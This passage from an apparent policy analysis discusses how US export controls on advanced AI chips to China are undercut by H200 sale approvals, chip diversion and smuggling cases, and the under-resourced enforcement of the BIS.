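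The United States has also undercut its own controls. BIS relaxed its review of H200 sales in January 2026, and the House committee cites later reports that more than 400,000 of these chips could reach leading Chinese companies. That is twice Huawei's estimated output for 2025, and the chips would provide over 500 times the computing power that one data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence. If they arrive, the rental control will have less effect and Chinese companies will have less reason to buy from Huawei.

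SemiAnalysis expects some Chinese developers to train their models in China and run them for customers abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. These developers could stay under the rule's threshold, since a finished model can easily run at many small sites.

### BIS's capacity to enforce the rules

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. Even if the true number is half that, BIS has failed to stop hundreds of thousands of chips from reaching China.

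Prosecutors have brought some big cases. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China. The three allegedly used dummy servers to deceive auditors. If the diverted servers cost as much per chip as ByteDance's Malaysian project, they would have held about 36,000 chips, under 5 percent of SemiAnalysis's total. In another case, warehouse workers relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name and declared them as adapters.

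The House committee calls export enforcement under-resourced and mostly reactive. Investigators often start only after the chips have changed hands, and then have to trace them through shell companies and false labels. Inspections in China need permission from the Chinese authorities and can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security staff escort the inspectors. Inspecting a data centre in Malaysia should be easier. The Business Times reports that Malaysia plans to alert its data centres about companies on the American blacklist.

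The committee also blames the law for tightly limiting civil penalties. The maximum is $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. This is low for paperwork offences, but an exporter that illegally ships $100 million of chips could owe $200 million. The low chance of detection is probably a bigger problem than the size of the fine.

The committee asks Congress to give BIS and the Justice Department more money and staff. BIS will need both to handle the licence applications that the November rule creates. But more money would not prevent every delay, since BIS reportedly held back DeepSeek's listing for fear of Beijing's reaction.
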